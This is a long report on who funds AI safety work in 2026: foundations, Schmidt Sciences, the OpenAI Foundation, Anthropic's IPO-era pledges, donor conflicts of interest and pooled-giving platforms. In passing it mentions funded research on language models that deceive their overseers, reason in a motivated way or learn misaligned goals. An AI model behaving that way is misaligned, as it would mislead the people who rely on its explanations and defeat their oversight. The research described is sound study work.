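Humanity AI grants range from $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years. The rules would exclude most AI safety researchers even if security were on the list, because the people most affected by a technology must define a project's goals and lead the work, and projects that are only research are out of scope. A team of computer scientists who want to measure whether models deceive their overseers would fail both tests. Audits that check whether AI systems work as intended are eligible, but only as part of community-led work in education, the economy or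 the arts.

The call also prioritizes open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, over closed ones. This suits a funder that wants communities to control their own tools. People worried about mass-casualty misuse tend to be warier of open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw a downloaded model or stop users from removing its safeguards. Many of these people also use such models for research, so they don't always disagree with the funder, but they could see added risk in a grant that the funder counts as progress because it spreads open-weight models.

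### Schmidt Sciences

Schmidt Sciences takes almost the opposite approach, funding technical research at universities and choosing projects for their scientific value. Its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (February 2025) announced 27 projects to develop technical methods for testing and evaluating large models. The projects received an average of about $370,000 each. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*, grantees could also get computing from the Center for AI Safety and access to OpenAI's models. Zico Kolter, one of the grantees, sits on OpenAI's board.

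Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports that Schmidt Sciences awarded Aylin Caliskan $300,000 to study when and why language models engage in motivated reasoning, the human habit of arguing towards a conclusion one already prefers. A model that did this could give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. That would be a problem for people who rely on AI for important decisions and for people who hope to catch dangerous models by reading their reasoning.

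Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* explains the focus on universities. AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models, but they have stronger commercial reasons to improve their products than to study basic questions whose benefits are distant or shared by everyone. Schmidt Sciences calls this basic research a global public good, meaning that nobody can capture enough of its value to pay for all of it. Coefficient Giving could make the same argument, and in this area the two funders pay for the same kind of work.

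Schmidt Sciences held three calls for proposals in 2026. It says the broadest, on the science of trustworthy AI, offered either up to $1 million or $1 million to $5 million for projects of one to three years. The upper tier is many times larger than the typical grant of 2025. *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, Oregon State University's notice to its scientists, lists the call's first aim as characterising and forecasting misalignment. This research, which counts as AI safety even under a narrow definition, would study why models can still learn goals that fail in new conditions, under pressure or over long interactions, despite their developers' safety measures.

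The second call was on interpretability. The third, run jointly with Google DeepMind, ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, was on multi-agent safety, which covers the risks that may arise when many AI systems interact, even if each is safe on its own. The funders offered up to $10 million in total, with one tier of awards up to $300,000 and another from $300,000 to $1 million. They haven't published how much each will pay, so Schmidt Sciences' share is unknown.

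By 1 November 2026 Schmidt Sciences had announced no awards from any of the three calls, according to Manifund. Schmidt Sciences had promised decisions on the first two by the summer. Michael Belinsky, who led the programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, and Schmidt Sciences' website still listed no successor. The delays cast doubt on Manifund's estimate that Schmidt Sciences will give $20 million in 2026. If it gives all of that money in 2027 instead, mainstream funders' share of Manifund's 2026 total, on the narrowest definition, falls from 1.6% to about 0.5%.

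The programme's money is mainstream, but it isn't entirely separate from the older safety community. Its advisory board, which helps decide what it studies, includes Ajeya Cotra, who worked for years at Open Philanthropy, and JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Schmidt Sciences has also supported Yoshua Bengio's safety research.

AI safety is also a small part of what Schmidt Sciences does with AI. In November 2025 Schmidt Sciences (2025) offered 28 scholars more than $18 million in fellowships through its AI2050 programme, nearly twice the amount of its first safety awards. Some fellows work on safer models, while others build AI systems that do science or medical research.

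Established foundations outside Humanity AI have mostly funded uses of AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in 2025 that the Gates Foundation and Ballmer Group were among the funders that promised $1 billion over 15 years for tools to help public defenders, parole officers and social workers. In October 2026 the Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation announced $50 million to help cities improve public services with AI. These grants may do a lot of good, but anyone adding up philanthropic money for AI could mistake them for a large new source of safety funding.

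### The Navigation Fund's $20 million a year

The Navigation Fund, Jed McCaleb's foundation, would have been a bigger safety funder than Schmidt Sciences if it had given the $20 million a year it once announced. If it had given that money in 2025 and Manifund had counted it as mainstream, the mainstream share for that year under the narrowest definition would have been about 5% instead of 1.8%.

The foundation may have given money without publicising it. McCaleb also founded the Astera Institute, which mainly backs Simplex, a group that studies how neural networks represent the world. So some of his money reaches AI safety researchers, but there is no sign that it amounts to $20 million a year.

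No outsider can force a donor to carry out a plan like this, or even to explain why it lapsed. Humanity AI's promise is more secure because ten well-known institutions made it together and would be embarrassed to drop it. But it is also a promise about total spending, and the members decide what counts toward that total.

### The case for present harms

The foundations defend their choices partly by pointing to social media. In Open Society's 2023 announcement, Laleh Ispahani argued that governments' failure to regulate social media had led to harms ranging from threats to children's safety to the erosion of democracy, and that AI could do more damage. Ispahani's examples of harm from AI were risk scores that keep people in prison needlessly, deepfakes and future job losses. Ispahani concluded that accountability should be built early, before the companies become too powerful to regulate.

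Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* also argues that more people should have a say. In it, Siegel's president, Katy Knight, denies that AI's future is a technical problem for engineers to solve. Siegel and the other members cite Pew Research Center surveys in which half of American adults felt more concerned than excited about AI's growing use, and 55% wanted more control over its use in their own lives. These figures support giving people more say, but they don't show which harms people would choose to work on. Someone who fears losing control of AI would also give both answers.

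Foundations also have a practical reason to avoid technical research. MacArthur's Palfrey told Fast Company that the foundation's entire $9 billion is far less than what technology companies and their investors are spending. Michele Jawando of Omidyar wants to support researchers, advocates and young people who can help policymakers change companies' incentives. A foundation with decades of experience in labour rights or higher education can plausibly do that well, but it would have to hire new staff before it could judge a proposal on deceptive models.

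Some foundations seem to doubt the predictions of catastrophe. The Mellon Foundation's *2026 Higher Learning Program Open Call for Concepts* (2025) invites humanities scholars to question both "techno-utopian promises and apocalyptic predictions", and the assumption that AI is intelligent in the way humans are. But a program could do great damage without thinking like a person, for example by finding weaknesses in computer networks or helping someone design a pathogen.

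The obvious objection is that these foundations neglect the worst outcomes. Courts and regulators can correct biased lending software, which harms people every day, but nobody could reverse a catastrophe that killed most of the population. If the lesson of social media is to act before a harm becomes widespread, that is also a reason to study loss of control now, because a funder that waits for documented cases will be too late to prevent any harm that can happen only once.

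The foundations have rarely answered this directly. Their best reply would be that institutions built to address present harms would also help with future ones. A legal duty to let outsiders test models, or protection for employees who report dangers, would help against both discrimination and catastrophe. This argument is persuasive for general rules on AI companies, which the Center for Democracy and Technology or AI Now might help to win. It is much less persuasive for guidance to colleges or a project on collective memory, and none of these would supply the technical knowledge that testers need.

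The foundations could also reply that AI safety no longer needs them. Manifund expects private funders to give AI safety about $1.85 billion in 2026, more than 18 times Humanity AI's yearly average. This doesn't prove that AI safety is better funded than work on AI and society, which governments, universities and other foundations also pay for. But the figures suggest it is, and a Ford grantmaker could reasonably ask why Ford should give to AI safety too. The answer would have to be that AI safety needs donors independent of Moskovitz and the AI companies, or that the danger is large enough to justify far more than $1.85 billion.

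### What convergence would look like

Packard, a Humanity AI member, has already funded technical research. Besides making grants to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, it backed the AI Safety Fund, which supports such research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Packard alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The fund began in October 2023 with just over $10 million from all its backers, made its latest grants in December 2025 and now appears to be winding down. If Packard made another such grant under Humanity AI's security heading, it would show that the coalition accepts this work as part of its mission.

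A stronger sign would be a grant from the pooled fund for a stated purpose such as preventing loss of control or testing whether models can help with biological weapons. Because all ten members put their names to that fund, the grant would be hard to attribute to one programme officer's interest. It could be small at first. Five percent of the members' planned total would be $5 million a year, half of what Schmidt Sciences gave in 2025. A Ford or MacArthur contribution to a future round of the Alignment Project would be an equally strong sign, because other scientists would choose the projects.

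Joint statements are weaker evidence that foundations now fund research they would previously have turned down. The Pro-Human AI Coalition links the Future of Life Institute with more than 50 organisations and plans joint work on policy, messaging and economic incentives, which its members can do without any foundation funding such research.

AI safety funders could also move toward the subjects that mainstream foundations already support. The Future of Life Institute's programme for video-makers and other online creators now prioritises content on the AI industry's "race-to-replace" workers, as well as on loss of control. The GTR AI Safety Fund's subjects include AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour. If this continues, both groups may be funding work on jobs and the power of AI companies well before Ford or MacArthur funds research on misaligned models. Their combined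 grants would then look like growth in AI safety funding, even though the mainstream foundations would still be funding the same kind of work as before.

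## Money from AI companies and their staff

AI companies and their owners could give AI safety far more than general-purpose foundations have. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which Berger likened to four or five more Gates Foundations. That is more than 20 times what Manifund expects private funders to give AI safety in 2026, but it covers giving to every cause. According to Stan, the projection also depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

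Anthropic did so in November 2026. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) cites a similar estimate from May by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who put the extra giving at $37 billion a year or more. Ransohoff's estimate had been circulating for months when Berger gave his, so the two support each other less than they seem to. Ransohoff's figure is also for intended giving, and Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe".

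### How shares become grants

A nonprofit can't pay salaries with shares in a private company, and it may struggle to find a buyer for them. A stock-market listing lets anyone buy the shares, but insiders usually agree to a lockup, which bars them from selling for some months after the listing.

Once the lockup ends, an employee can donate shares, or sell them and donate the cash. Donating shares usually saves American donors capital gains tax. Many use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that legally owns whatever the donor puts in. The donor gets the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later. No law sets a deadline for those grants, so money can count as given to charity for years before any working charity receives it.

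According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), Anthropic matches the shares its employees pledge to charity, three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. If a longer-serving employee gives shares worth $1 million, charities receive $4 million in total.

A company can also set aside shares itself, or a foundation can own part of the company from the start. In both cases an institution chooses the recipients, while employees' gifts depend on thousands of separate decisions.

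### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI and can appoint its board. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values the stake at about $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. Investors valued the company at roughly $850 billion earlier in 2026, which would make the stake worth about $220 billion. OpenAI's shares were still private when Olson wrote in October, so there was no public market price to check either valuation against.

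The foundation has three priority programmes: life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. It is developing separate work on AI's economic effects. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the AI resilience programme, which covers biological threats, cyber-attacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people.

Model safety is the only one of these four subjects that falls entirely within AI safety in the narrow sense. The biological work fits where it guards against people using AI to make weapons, and less well where it prepares for natural outbreaks. Work on young people is AI and society work. The foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million of AI resilience grants, but it didn't say how much each subject would get. Nothing published suggests an even split, which would give model safety about $33 million.

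By 1 November the foundation hadn't published a list of these grants, and Manifund found no way for AI safety groups to apply for money. The foundation had named three people working on AI resilience and was hiring for 15 roles across its programmes, including a programme officer for model safety. It had taken down an earlier advert for a director of work on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that software behaves as intended.

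By late September the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes, about 0.15% of the lower value of its stake. If it gave away 5% of that value a year, the rate American law sets for private foundations, it would give $6.5 billion annually, more than three times what Manifund expects from all private AI safety funders in 2026. The foundation's wealth is in unlisted shares, so it can't easily raise that much cash, and its small new team couldn't spend it well. Still, it has so far given little relative to its assets, and most of its AI safety funding has been promised but not yet paid.

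The OpenAI Foundation's control of OpenAI's board may matter more than its grants. Because the foundation can replace OpenAI's directors, it could insist on slower releases or more safety research inside the company, and OpenAI could pay for that research itself, without a grant.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier listing, and valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and had fallen to $87.64 by the end of the third day of trading.

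Three pools of Anthropic shares could go to charity. Anthropic announced the newest, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, in October. It holds 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, worth about $70 billion at the listing price. The board may add up to 2% more each time the share price rises by half, starting from $83, so the first increase would need a price of $124.50. According to Anthropic's filing, quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), the price must close above the threshold on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days.

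The second pool is pledges from Anthropic's employees and the company's match. About half of the staff take part. Using a share price of about $95, TechCrunch estimated that they had pledged shares worth $23 billion, which the company would match with $53 billion. At the listing price, the pledges and match are worth about $66 billion together. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

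The third and largest pool is the founders' pledge. All seven have promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company, worth about $112 billion at the listing price. They face the longest lockup, up to a year, though they may be able to sell some shares after about six months.

The founders already have some cash that the lockup doesn't restrict. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*, each sold about 3.38 million shares in the listing for roughly $280 million. Together they received nearly $2 billion, about the same total that Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, gives for all existing shareholders who sold. If the founders gave away 80% of this cash before tax, that would be almost $1.6 billion, nearly as much as the whole field expects from private funders in 2026. What they do with it will be an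 early sign of how quickly they mean to give.

The three pools are worth about $248 billion at the listing price, or 17% of the company. Anthropic puts the share at "roughly 20%". The difference may come from rounding, shares that staff have already given away, or the new shares issued in the listing.

### Which promises bind

| Source | Approximate value | How firm it is | Who chooses the recipients |
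|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $130 billion or more | The foundation already owns the shares | The foundation |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has set the shares aside in a company it owns, with no timetable for giving them away | Anthropic's board, for now |
| Anthropic staff pledges and match | $66 billion | Irreversible once the shares reach a charity or donor-advised fund | Mostly individual employees |
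| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion | Not legally binding | Each founder |

Canelakes reports that Anthropic, in its filing, describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients. They may well keep their word, since they made the promise when they started the company and breaking it would embarrass them. But no charity could sue for the money, and a founder who divorced, changed their mind or found a better use for the shares could keep them.

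The Public Benefit Fund looks firmer because its shares have already moved to a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, but no outside charity has a claim on them. Anthropic's board will decide how to distribute the shares until it approves another arrangement, which the company has promised to describe in the coming months. The filing also allows the fund to sell its shares.

The matching programme has a longer record. Anthropic reported $541 million of expenses for it in 2025, about 4% of its operating costs. After Anthropic showed its figures to prospective investors, Weinberg pointed out in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that these gifts cost other shareholders money. A public company could come under pressure to give less.

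Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives it some protection against that pressure. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty gives them a defence if investors object to a large donation, but it doesn't oblige them to make one.

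### Who will decide Anthropic's grants

Anthropic's board, which controls the Public Benefit Fund for now, has seven directors. The company's founders can choose three of them because they hold a special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects the other four. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

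In principle, people who don't profit from Anthropic's shares choose most of the directors who will decide where $70 billion goes. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

Even a fully independent board might give little of this fund to AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because it has commercial as well as public value. The fund is for things that fit less well inside a business, such as large donations to traditional nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people. Anthropic's main example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

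Anthropic's recent gifts include $400 million for purposes other than AI safety in the narrow sense. Of this, $200 million is for studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and $50 million is for nonprofits around San Francisco, where the first recipients included a food bank and the firefighters' toy programme. The remaining $150 million pays for Claude Corps, which places early-career workers in nonprofits. According to Fortune (2026), at least 400 host organisations will each receive $10,000 and free credits for Anthropic's model, Claude. That probably helps the hosts, and it also introduces them to Anthropic's product.

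The founders and staff are therefore the more likely source of safety grants, but nobody has published how they plan to divide their money. The nonprofits that told Pollard they were preparing for the money worked on global poverty and wild animals. One founder reportedly plans a gift to Trump Accounts, a government savings scheme for children.

Suppose the founders and staff give away their $178 billion evenly over ten years and the share price stays at $83. If 1% went to AI safety, the field would gain about $180 million a year, less than Manifund's estimate for the OpenAI Foundation in 2026. About 10% would match what private funders are expected to give the field this year. Coefficient Giving spent roughly 40% of its 2025 money on AI and other catastrophic risks. The same share of the founders' and staff's giving would be $7 billion a year, nearly four times the field's expected 2026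 total.

Even if every pledge is honoured, AI safety could receive a modest supplement or more money than it has ever had, depending on the preferences of seven founders and a few thousand employees. The most useful evidence about those preferences won't exist until the staff start to give in 2027.

### Smaller company channels

AI companies have also paid directly for outside safety research, but in far smaller amounts. Their main joint effort, the Frontier Model Forum's small AI Safety Fund, seems to be winding down. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also contribute to Britain's Alignment Project.

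Companies that supply the AI industry also give. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, has promised British researchers computing valued at $250 million, and Mercor, which recruits specialists to help train models, has its own fund. Computing is useful to teams that study large models, but they can't spend it on rent, and its value depends on the price Nvidia would otherwise have charged. Researchers in other fields can also use it, so adding the full $250 million to the total for AI safety would overstate that total.

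Researchers funded through these channels at least know whose money they are taking, whereas a grant from a donor-advised fund may come from an AI company's shares without the recipient ever knowing.

### Would these donors pay to restrain their own industry?

Many people inside effective altruism worry about what will happen if AI wealth becomes the main source of support for groups that are supposed to watch over AI companies. They expect thousands of sincere donors on Anthropic's staff, with similar jobs, friends and advisers, to favor the same kinds of work without conspiring to do so. Research that helps a company make its models safer would attract money more easily than a campaign to stop the company from training more powerful models, even if nobody ever told a grantee what to write.

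They usually compare this funding to drug companies paying for research on their own products. Such research can be honest and the drugs can be good, but the researchers would still find it hard to publish a result that threatened their funding. On this view, the money does harm once an organisation depends on it, whether or not the organisation ever has bad news to report.

Anthropic's business plan makes the conflict worse. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company's core plan is to have AI do more and more of the work of improving AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to rivals if it can't do this. Some safety groups consider this the most dangerous thing an AI company could do and want governments to prevent it. They would be asking Anthropic's shareholders to fund a campaign that could wipe out much of the value of their shares.

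The form of the gifts has the same effect. Donor-advised funds are charities, so they can't give freely to the 501(c)(4) groups that do most of the lobbying. The Public Benefit Fund is an LLC and faces no such limit, but Anthropic promised in the October announcement not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Token Runner notes that the filing doesn't repeat this promise. Even a donor who strongly favours a pause in AI development would find it easier to fund a laboratory than a campaign for a law.

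Anthropic does fund some political work on regulation. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That doesn't show that it would fund work in support of regulation it opposed.

Jaan Tallinn is a better counterexample. He was an early investor in Anthropic, yet his stated priorities as a donor include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, committees with the power to veto projects, and off-switches. Wealth from AI therefore doesn't force a donor to oppose restraint. But Tallinn had been giving to AI safety for years before Anthropic existed and had made a fortune elsewhere, so his position differs from that of an engineer whose savings, career and friends all come from one AI company.

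Some of the critics expect shares in Anthropic to supply more than 40% of the money for AI safety nonprofits. They also expect groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies to grow more slowly than the rest of the field. Neither prediction can be tested yet, but both could be by about 2031. The OpenAI Foundation is the only funder in Manifund's table whose money clearly comes from an AI company's shares, and it accounts for about 13% of the 2026 total. From 2027, gifts from Anthropic's employees could quickly raise the percentage that comes from AI company shares.

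The second prediction would be hard to interpret even if it came true. Campaign groups might grow slowly because donors avoid them, because their work costs less than technical research, or because they are less good at their work. A stronger test would compare which applicants AI-company donors and equally wealthy donors without AI shares fund from the same list.

### If AI shares fall

The other danger is that safety budgets will rise and fall with AI share prices. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on the value of those companies. Between Anthropic's first day of trading and the following Monday, the estimated value of the Public Benefit Fund and the staff's matched pledges fell by $12 billion, more than six times what Manifund expects private funders to give AI safety in 2026.

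The drop didn't hurt any grantees, because nobody had promised them the money. A similar drop could hurt groups that hire staff or sign leases because they expect gifts, as some of FTX's grantees did in 2022. Anthropic is a much sounder source of money than FTX was, since it has real customers and its shares have a public price, but even a sound company's shares can halve in a bad year.

How much this would matter depends on why the shares fell. If AI progress stalled, there would be less money for safety but also less urgent need for it. In a strategy they call mission hedging, some philanthropists deliberately hold shares in a dangerous industry so that they have the most money when the problem has grown fastest. The strategy would fail badly if share prices crashed because an AI system had caused a disaster or governments had suddenly imposed strict limits. Investigators and regulators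 would then need more help just as their donors became poorer.

Donors can remove most of this risk by selling AI shares as soon as they are allowed to and diversifying. They can also pay for several years of work in advance, which protects a nonprofit's budget from changes in the market. With either step, they would miss out on gains if the shares kept rising. A donor who believes that Anthropic will keep growing may prefer to wait and give more later, which is another reason to expect gifts to be slow.

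### What funders have done about it

The Astralis Foundation has the strictest policy on donations of any large funder. It accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. It pools gifts from more than a dozen donors in several countries, none of whom dominates. Groups that Astralis funds can therefore criticise Anthropic without worrying about upsetting the people who fund them. Astralis is also exploring whether to fund oversight of AI companies, where that freedom would be most useful.

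The policy protects only a small part of the field. Astralis planned to reach about $100 million in 2026, around 5% of Manifund's total, and it has ruled out what may become the largest source of new money. As Manifund describes it, the policy also doesn't cover outside investors, so a venture capitalist who made a fortune by backing AI companies might still be able to give.

Coefficient Giving has dealt with a different conflict of interest, because it sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI or biosecurity and also funds policy work that could affect them. In October 2026 it announced that by default neither it nor Good Ventures would keep such stakes. They will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets. Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

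Under this arrangement, a policy grant won't make Coefficient's investments more valuable, and Coefficient can still back useful companies. The malaria charity holds shares of uncertain worth, but it will gain from any money they bring in.

The arrangement doesn't cover the much better-known stake in Anthropic that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna acquired as early investors. A spokesperson told The New York Times that the couple moved it into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. They haven't disclosed which nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether it still holds the shares or what it will spend the proceeds on. If any of the money later supports AI safety, the field's largest donors will have more to give when Anthropic does well.

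Redwood Research helped OpenAI investigate a serious failure at the company while relying mainly on funding from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors had invested in OpenAI's closest rival. Nothing suggests that this influenced the investigation, and the donors removed the crudest motive for interfering by giving up any personal profit. But OpenAI could easily have used the connection to dismiss findings it disliked. Publicly disclosing who holds the shares and when they will sell would address this better than asking people to trust the donors.

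Neither policy changes what donors believe. Someone who has spent five years at Anthropic may sincerely think that careful companies should build powerful AI before careless ones do, and will probably still think so after selling every share. The only remedy is other large donors who disagree, most obviously governments or foundations with no connection to the industry. So far, general-purpose foundations have shown little interest in this work, and most government money goes to the governments' own institutes.

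### Are these donors mainstream?

At least some of Anthropic's founders are not mainstream donors, judging by where their giving began. They formed their ideas about charity before AI made them rich. Dario Amodei described his donations in a guest post for the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2010, more than a decade before starting the company. Jared Kaplan, another founder, recalls that he and Amodei, as doctoral students, discussed which causes could do the most good. Trump's allies have used Amodei's post to attack the company, quoting its comparison of how bad it is for an adult to die and for an infant to die.

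Anthropic had about 5,300 staff at its listing, and many of the newer ones surely joined for the same reasons that people join any successful technology firm. But the early employees have more valuable shares and a more generous match. TechCrunch's figures imply that the company adds an average of about $2.30 for every dollar pledged. The match is either three for one or one for one, so longer-serving staff made about two-thirds of the pledges by value, and their pledges plus the company's match on them make up nearly four-fifths of the total. Anthropic recruited heavily from the AI safety community in its early years, so a good part of this money should probably be counted with the older donors' money too.

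The OpenAI Foundation is easier to call mainstream because its money comes from a company that effective altruists neither founded nor control. Its first priority is medical research, and safety is one part of its programme. However, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI's original nonprofit, and the foundation has since hired people from the safety field.

The Amodeis and their early colleagues were concerned about AI long before the public was, so their giving isn't evidence that public alarm has brought in new donors. A nonprofit worried about relying on Moskovitz has more reason to count them as new donors, because they would make their own decisions and one of them might fund a project that Coefficient Giving had rejected. But Moskovitz's early investment and the staff's new fortunes are both in Anthropic, so a fall in its share price could leave all of them with less to give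 at the same time.

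## New private donors and the people who advise them

Donors who made their money outside AI could protect safety groups against a fall in Anthropic's shares. Most of them have never funded AI safety and don't know which groups are good. They can ask a donor adviser for recommendations, put money in a pooled fund, join a platform where several donors share evaluations, or start their own foundation. These options differ mainly in how much say the donor keeps over where the money goes.

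### Asking an adviser

Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018. Longview describes its core work as educating and advising new donors at roughly the level of the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to give away at least half their wealth. According to Manifund, this service is for people who give at least $1 million a year. Longview designs a strategy with the donor, investigates possible grantees and recommends grants, any of which the donor can turn down.

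Longview offers a lighter service to people who give more than $100,000. It recommends three kinds of project to them: those that the largest donors probably won't fund in full, those that need a donor with a particular profile (such as a certain nationality), and those that would benefit from more varied donors.

This is sensible advice for donors who want their money to achieve something that would not have happened otherwise, but it also means that newcomers start from a list of gaps in Moskovitz's portfolio. Although they fund different groups from his, their choices depend largely on what his grantmakers have already decided.

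Donors at this level can also join Longview's private funds, including the Frontier AI Fund, which supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. The donor picks a subject, and Longview's grantmakers choose the grants. Longview reports on these funds only to their donors, so outsiders can't check its choices, but it says this lets it back riskier or confidential projects.

Coefficient Giving now also advises other donors. In November 2025 it offered free advice to anyone who wanted to give away a significant sum, with no firm minimum, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. By then, outside donors had given more than $300 million on its recommendation, mostly to global health. It now looks for partners who give over $250,000 a year, and in October 2026 it appointed Joe Huston to run an expanded advisory practice. Newcomers who follow its advice bring new money to AI safety, but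 they rely on the judgement of an organisation that already directs more than half of the field's funding.

### Joining a pooled fund

Donors to a pooled fund normally give up all choice of grants. Astralis's team of 12 finds grantees itself and doesn't accept unsolicited requests. In its first 18 months, Astralis gave more than $30 million to more than 15 groups, an average of about $2 million each. The groups include the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance.

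Manifund lists no minimum gift for Astralis, but donors must satisfy its gift acceptance policy, so an Anthropic engineer with $10 million would be refused. Astralis is the only one of the routes where the fund is more likely to refuse a donor than the donor is to refuse a grant.

JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023 and is still more or less its only full-time worker. The fund has made more than 150 grants since September 2023. It has no formal way to donate, so Manifund suggests writing to Zhang on LinkedIn. The fund is meant to fill urgent gaps, and one person can decide quickly. But if Manifund's $40 million estimate for 2026 is right, Zhang has unusually wide discretion for someone with so little staff.

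Pooled funds are common outside AI safety. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that wealthy families with hundreds of millions of dollars but only a handful of philanthropy staff favour them. ICONIQ Capital, which manages money for technology billionaires, has advised on about $750 million of grants in five years, and its pooled funds support causes such as ocean conservation and maternal health.

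The European AI & Society Fund is the closest mainstream equivalent to Astralis in Europe. It has awarded €13.6 million since 2020 to groups in 27 countries, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. Astralis gave away about twice as much in a year and a half, to far fewer organisations.

### Sharing evaluations on a platform

Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to give donors expert help while leaving the decision to them. The launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, invites anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year and asks that they see a real chance of spending $50,000 in the coming round.

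Donors first get access to all the applications and almost all the evaluations, without making any commitment. They can then rank projects in the order they would fund them, or rank evaluators and defer to the evaluators' choices. They can also bring their own evaluator.

Software calculates how much each donor pays towards each project. Suppose one donor has a budget of $1 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $3 million and would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, so the first donor pays $25,000 and the second pays $75,000. The second donor then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

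The split is meant to stop donors from waiting for each other to give. Lightcone Commons explains that investors want to invest first in a good company because early money buys more shares, but donors would rather give last, since someone else may fund the work and leave them more for the causes only they care about. A rule that everyone accepts in advance removes much of the reason to wait.

Donors can change their minds until all of them have approved the result. After that they have two months to pay, and anyone who doesn't is barred from later rounds. The fee is 5% on top of the grants, or $50,000 on $1 million, made up of 3% for the platform and 2% for the evaluators. Large donors pay less.

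Habryka estimates that a donor needs two or three hours if they bring an evaluator they trust, about ten to choose among unfamiliar evaluators, and about 50 to pick projects without any evaluator. Most rich people with a business to run will therefore rely on someone else's recommendations.

Nobody on the platform can veto another donor's grant. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose software Lightcone helped to develop, had trouble with vetoes in 2026, when the company that runs its rounds declined to forward some of the grants its evaluators had recommended. The company's chief executive admitted that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from evaluators. The company has since asked a panel of nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. Lightcone's rule avoids such disputes but lets one donor fund a project that all the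 others consider harmful.

Habryka expected the first round to total $15–25 million, but it reached about $45 million, according to a later figure on the site. The gifts listed at launch add up to roughly $24 million, so the remaining $20 million or so came from the same donors giving more or from donors who joined later. If many of the later donors were new to AI safety, this would be one of the better signs that new money is arriving, but the site lists no additional funders.

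### Jan Beckers's own foundation

Jan Beckers is the clearest case of a donor from outside. He founded BIT Capital, a German investment firm, and in 2023 set up the Global Technology Risk Foundation in Berlin with his sister Lisa Beckers, who runs it. The foundation made grants for three years before the €50 million commitment announced in GTR Foundation's *German Tech Investor Jan Beckers Commits €50 Million to Reduce Risks* (2026). That commitment works out to between €7 million and €17 million a year.

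Applicants send a proposal of one to three pages and a CV. The foundation aims to reject the proposal, accept it or arrange a call within 21 days. It funds people more than specific projects, at any career stage and in any country, and offers them advice and contacts as well as money. Four people work there, including the two Beckerses, so the donor is closely involved in decisions and can refuse any proposal.

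This freedom led to different grants only in part. The foundation funds Apollo Research, a British group that tests whether models deceive their overseers and that older safety funders have also supported. It also funds Safe AI Germany and the KIRA Center, German groups that a grantmaker in California might easily have missed. Jan Beckers is also quoted on Astralis's homepage, so the foundation hasn't developed in isolation from the rest of the field.

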